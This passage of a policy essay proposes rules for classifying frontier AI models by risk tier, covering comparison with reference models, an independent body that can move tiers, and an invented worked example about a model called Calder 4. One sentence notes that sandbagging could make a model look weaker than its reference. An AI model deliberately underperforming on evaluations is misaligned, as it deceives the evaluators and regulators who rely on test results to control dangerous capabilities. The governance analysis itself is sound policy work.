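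On a plain reading, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, for example, would have failed the second condition, because it outscored Mythos Preview on two of the risk tests. Anthropic could have argued that one score came from a marking error, or used the code's exception for minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

Opus 5 is a more awkward case because it matched or beat Fable 5 on many general tests but, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, was weaker at the most worrying tasks, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. Anthropic had avoided training it on cybersecurity tasks. A strict reading of the rule would deny Opus 5 the shortcut because of its general ability, even if it was less dangerous. That is probably right, because a model with strong general abilities might recover the missing skill with a little extra training. The developer should have to test directly whether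 it can.

Comparisons on quick benchmarks become less informative as models improve. If the older model scores 97% and the new one 96%, the new one may still be much better at harder problems that the benchmark doesn't contain. Sandbagging could also make a model look weaker than the reference. The EU's conditions are a good base, but three changes would make them safer:

- The benchmark must be hard enough to show a difference between the two models.
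- The new model inherits the reference model's uncertainty, so a developer can't record a model cleared by comparison with Mythos 5 as clearly below CB-2.
- The developer gets one month, not six, to replace a reference model that turns out to be unsafe. Anthropic also relied on comparison for Sonnet 5, and six months is long enough for a company to release and replace a model like that.

Developers should also use comparison to raise tiers. If a model has reached a threshold, they should presume that a more capable successor has too.

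### Rule 7: Let an independent body move models up or down

Under the first six rules, the developer would still decide a model's tier. Rule 7 would let an independent body raise or lower that tier, within a deadline and subject to appeal.

Anthropic, itself a developer, supports part of this idea. It writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties judged whether each company's safety arguments were adequate. In the United States, two members of Congress have introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, it would license independent organisations to assess whether each very large developer has an adequate safety framework. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that a federal watchdog would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies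 they audited. As these sources describe the bill, auditors would assess a company's framework, so they could approve it without ruling on the tier of a particular model.

It may be too early for such a body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a discussion draft by the same two members and objected that the draft relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. The institute was especially worried that if Congress overrode state laws before building the federal system, neither might work in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would allow private assessors only if the government approved them and kept the authority to act when they failed.

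Finding assessors who know the subject and don't depend on the companies for work is a bigger problem than the number needed. If ten developers each released four frontier models a year, and three people spent 20 working days reviewing each one, the reviews would take 2,400 working days a year, or about 12 full-time staff at 200 days each. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter want the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and thought the EU would need much faster hiring and unusually high pay for government. Williams and Freund suggest that developers could encourage outside review organisations to form by promising to work with them.

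The body should therefore start with limited powers. A developer could raise a model's tier without approval, but would need the body's approval to lower it or to publish the weights of a model in a higher tier. To avoid the long waits of chemical regulation, the body would have 30 days to decide. If it missed the deadline, the developer could lower the tier provisionally, because the filters could be restored later. The developer still couldn't publish the weights, because publication can't be undone.

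The EU could soon come closest to this, since the Commission can already designate a model against its provider's wishes. The chairs have asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable" way for developers to contest the AI Act's presumption about computing power. Of the seven rules, this one would do most to reduce the conflict of interest, but it is the only one developers can't adopt on their own. The full version should wait until there are enough qualified reviewers.

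### An invented example

*Everything in this example is invented, including the company, the model, the tests and the results.*

A company called Calder finishes training Calder 4 on March 2. The training used five times as much computing power as Calder 3's, and Calder 3 was in the standard tier. Calder 4 therefore starts in the protected tier by default (rule 4), and only 40 named employees can use it. Calder has already published the condition for lifting the default for biology, which is a trial of beginners whose 95% confidence interval rules out a 50% increase in their success rate.

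Calder considers relying on its results for Calder 3 (rule 6). But Calder 4 scores higher on both the general and the biological benchmarks, so the comparison fails and Calder has to run the full tests.

After 20 working days, the results are mixed. Calder 4 scores 61% on a troubleshooting benchmark where experts average 45%. Four of six red-teamers think it would help a beginner substantially, while the other two think its mistakes would ruin the work. Nobody has tested whether it helps with physical laboratory tasks. Calder keeps the model in the protected tier for biology and labels the tier "suspected" (rule 2). In cybersecurity, the model failed all 20 exercises despite strong elicitation, so Calder records it as below that threshold on the basis of tests, with an estimated 1% chance of error (rule 1).

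Calder releases the model on April 15 with biology filters and exemptions for vetted researchers. The same day, it publishes a statement that includes the two sceptical red-teamers' views and describes the trial that could change its mind (rule 3). It schedules a review for September 30 (rule 5).

By then it has run the trial, using a harmless laboratory exercise that about a third of beginners can complete.

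| Group | Completed the exercise | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| With Calder 4 | 64 of 200 | 32% |
| Internet only | 60 of 200 | 30% |

The success rate with the model is 1.07 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.43. The trial therefore rules out a 50% increase, and Calder applies to the independent body to move the model to the standard tier (rule 7).

The body's reviewers notice that in July, after the trial began, Calder added a tool that plans experiments. The participants never used it. On day 24, the body moves the version without the tool to the standard tier and leaves the version with the tool in the protected tier. Calder appeals, arguing that the tool only saves time. A separate panel rejects the appeal because Calder has no test results for the version with the tool. In November, Calder releases a smaller model, Calder 4 Mini, and clears it by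 comparison with the version of Calder 4 without the tool.

In January, an outside researcher shows that anyone can attach a free planning tool to the standard version and get nearly the same results as with Calder's own tool. Without waiting for the body, Calder moves that version back to the protected tier the same day and turns its filters back on. Calder 4 Mini has lost its reference model, so Calder has one month to find another or test Mini fully.

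If Calder had published Calder 4's weights in November, it could still have changed the model's tier in January, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using the model without the filters.
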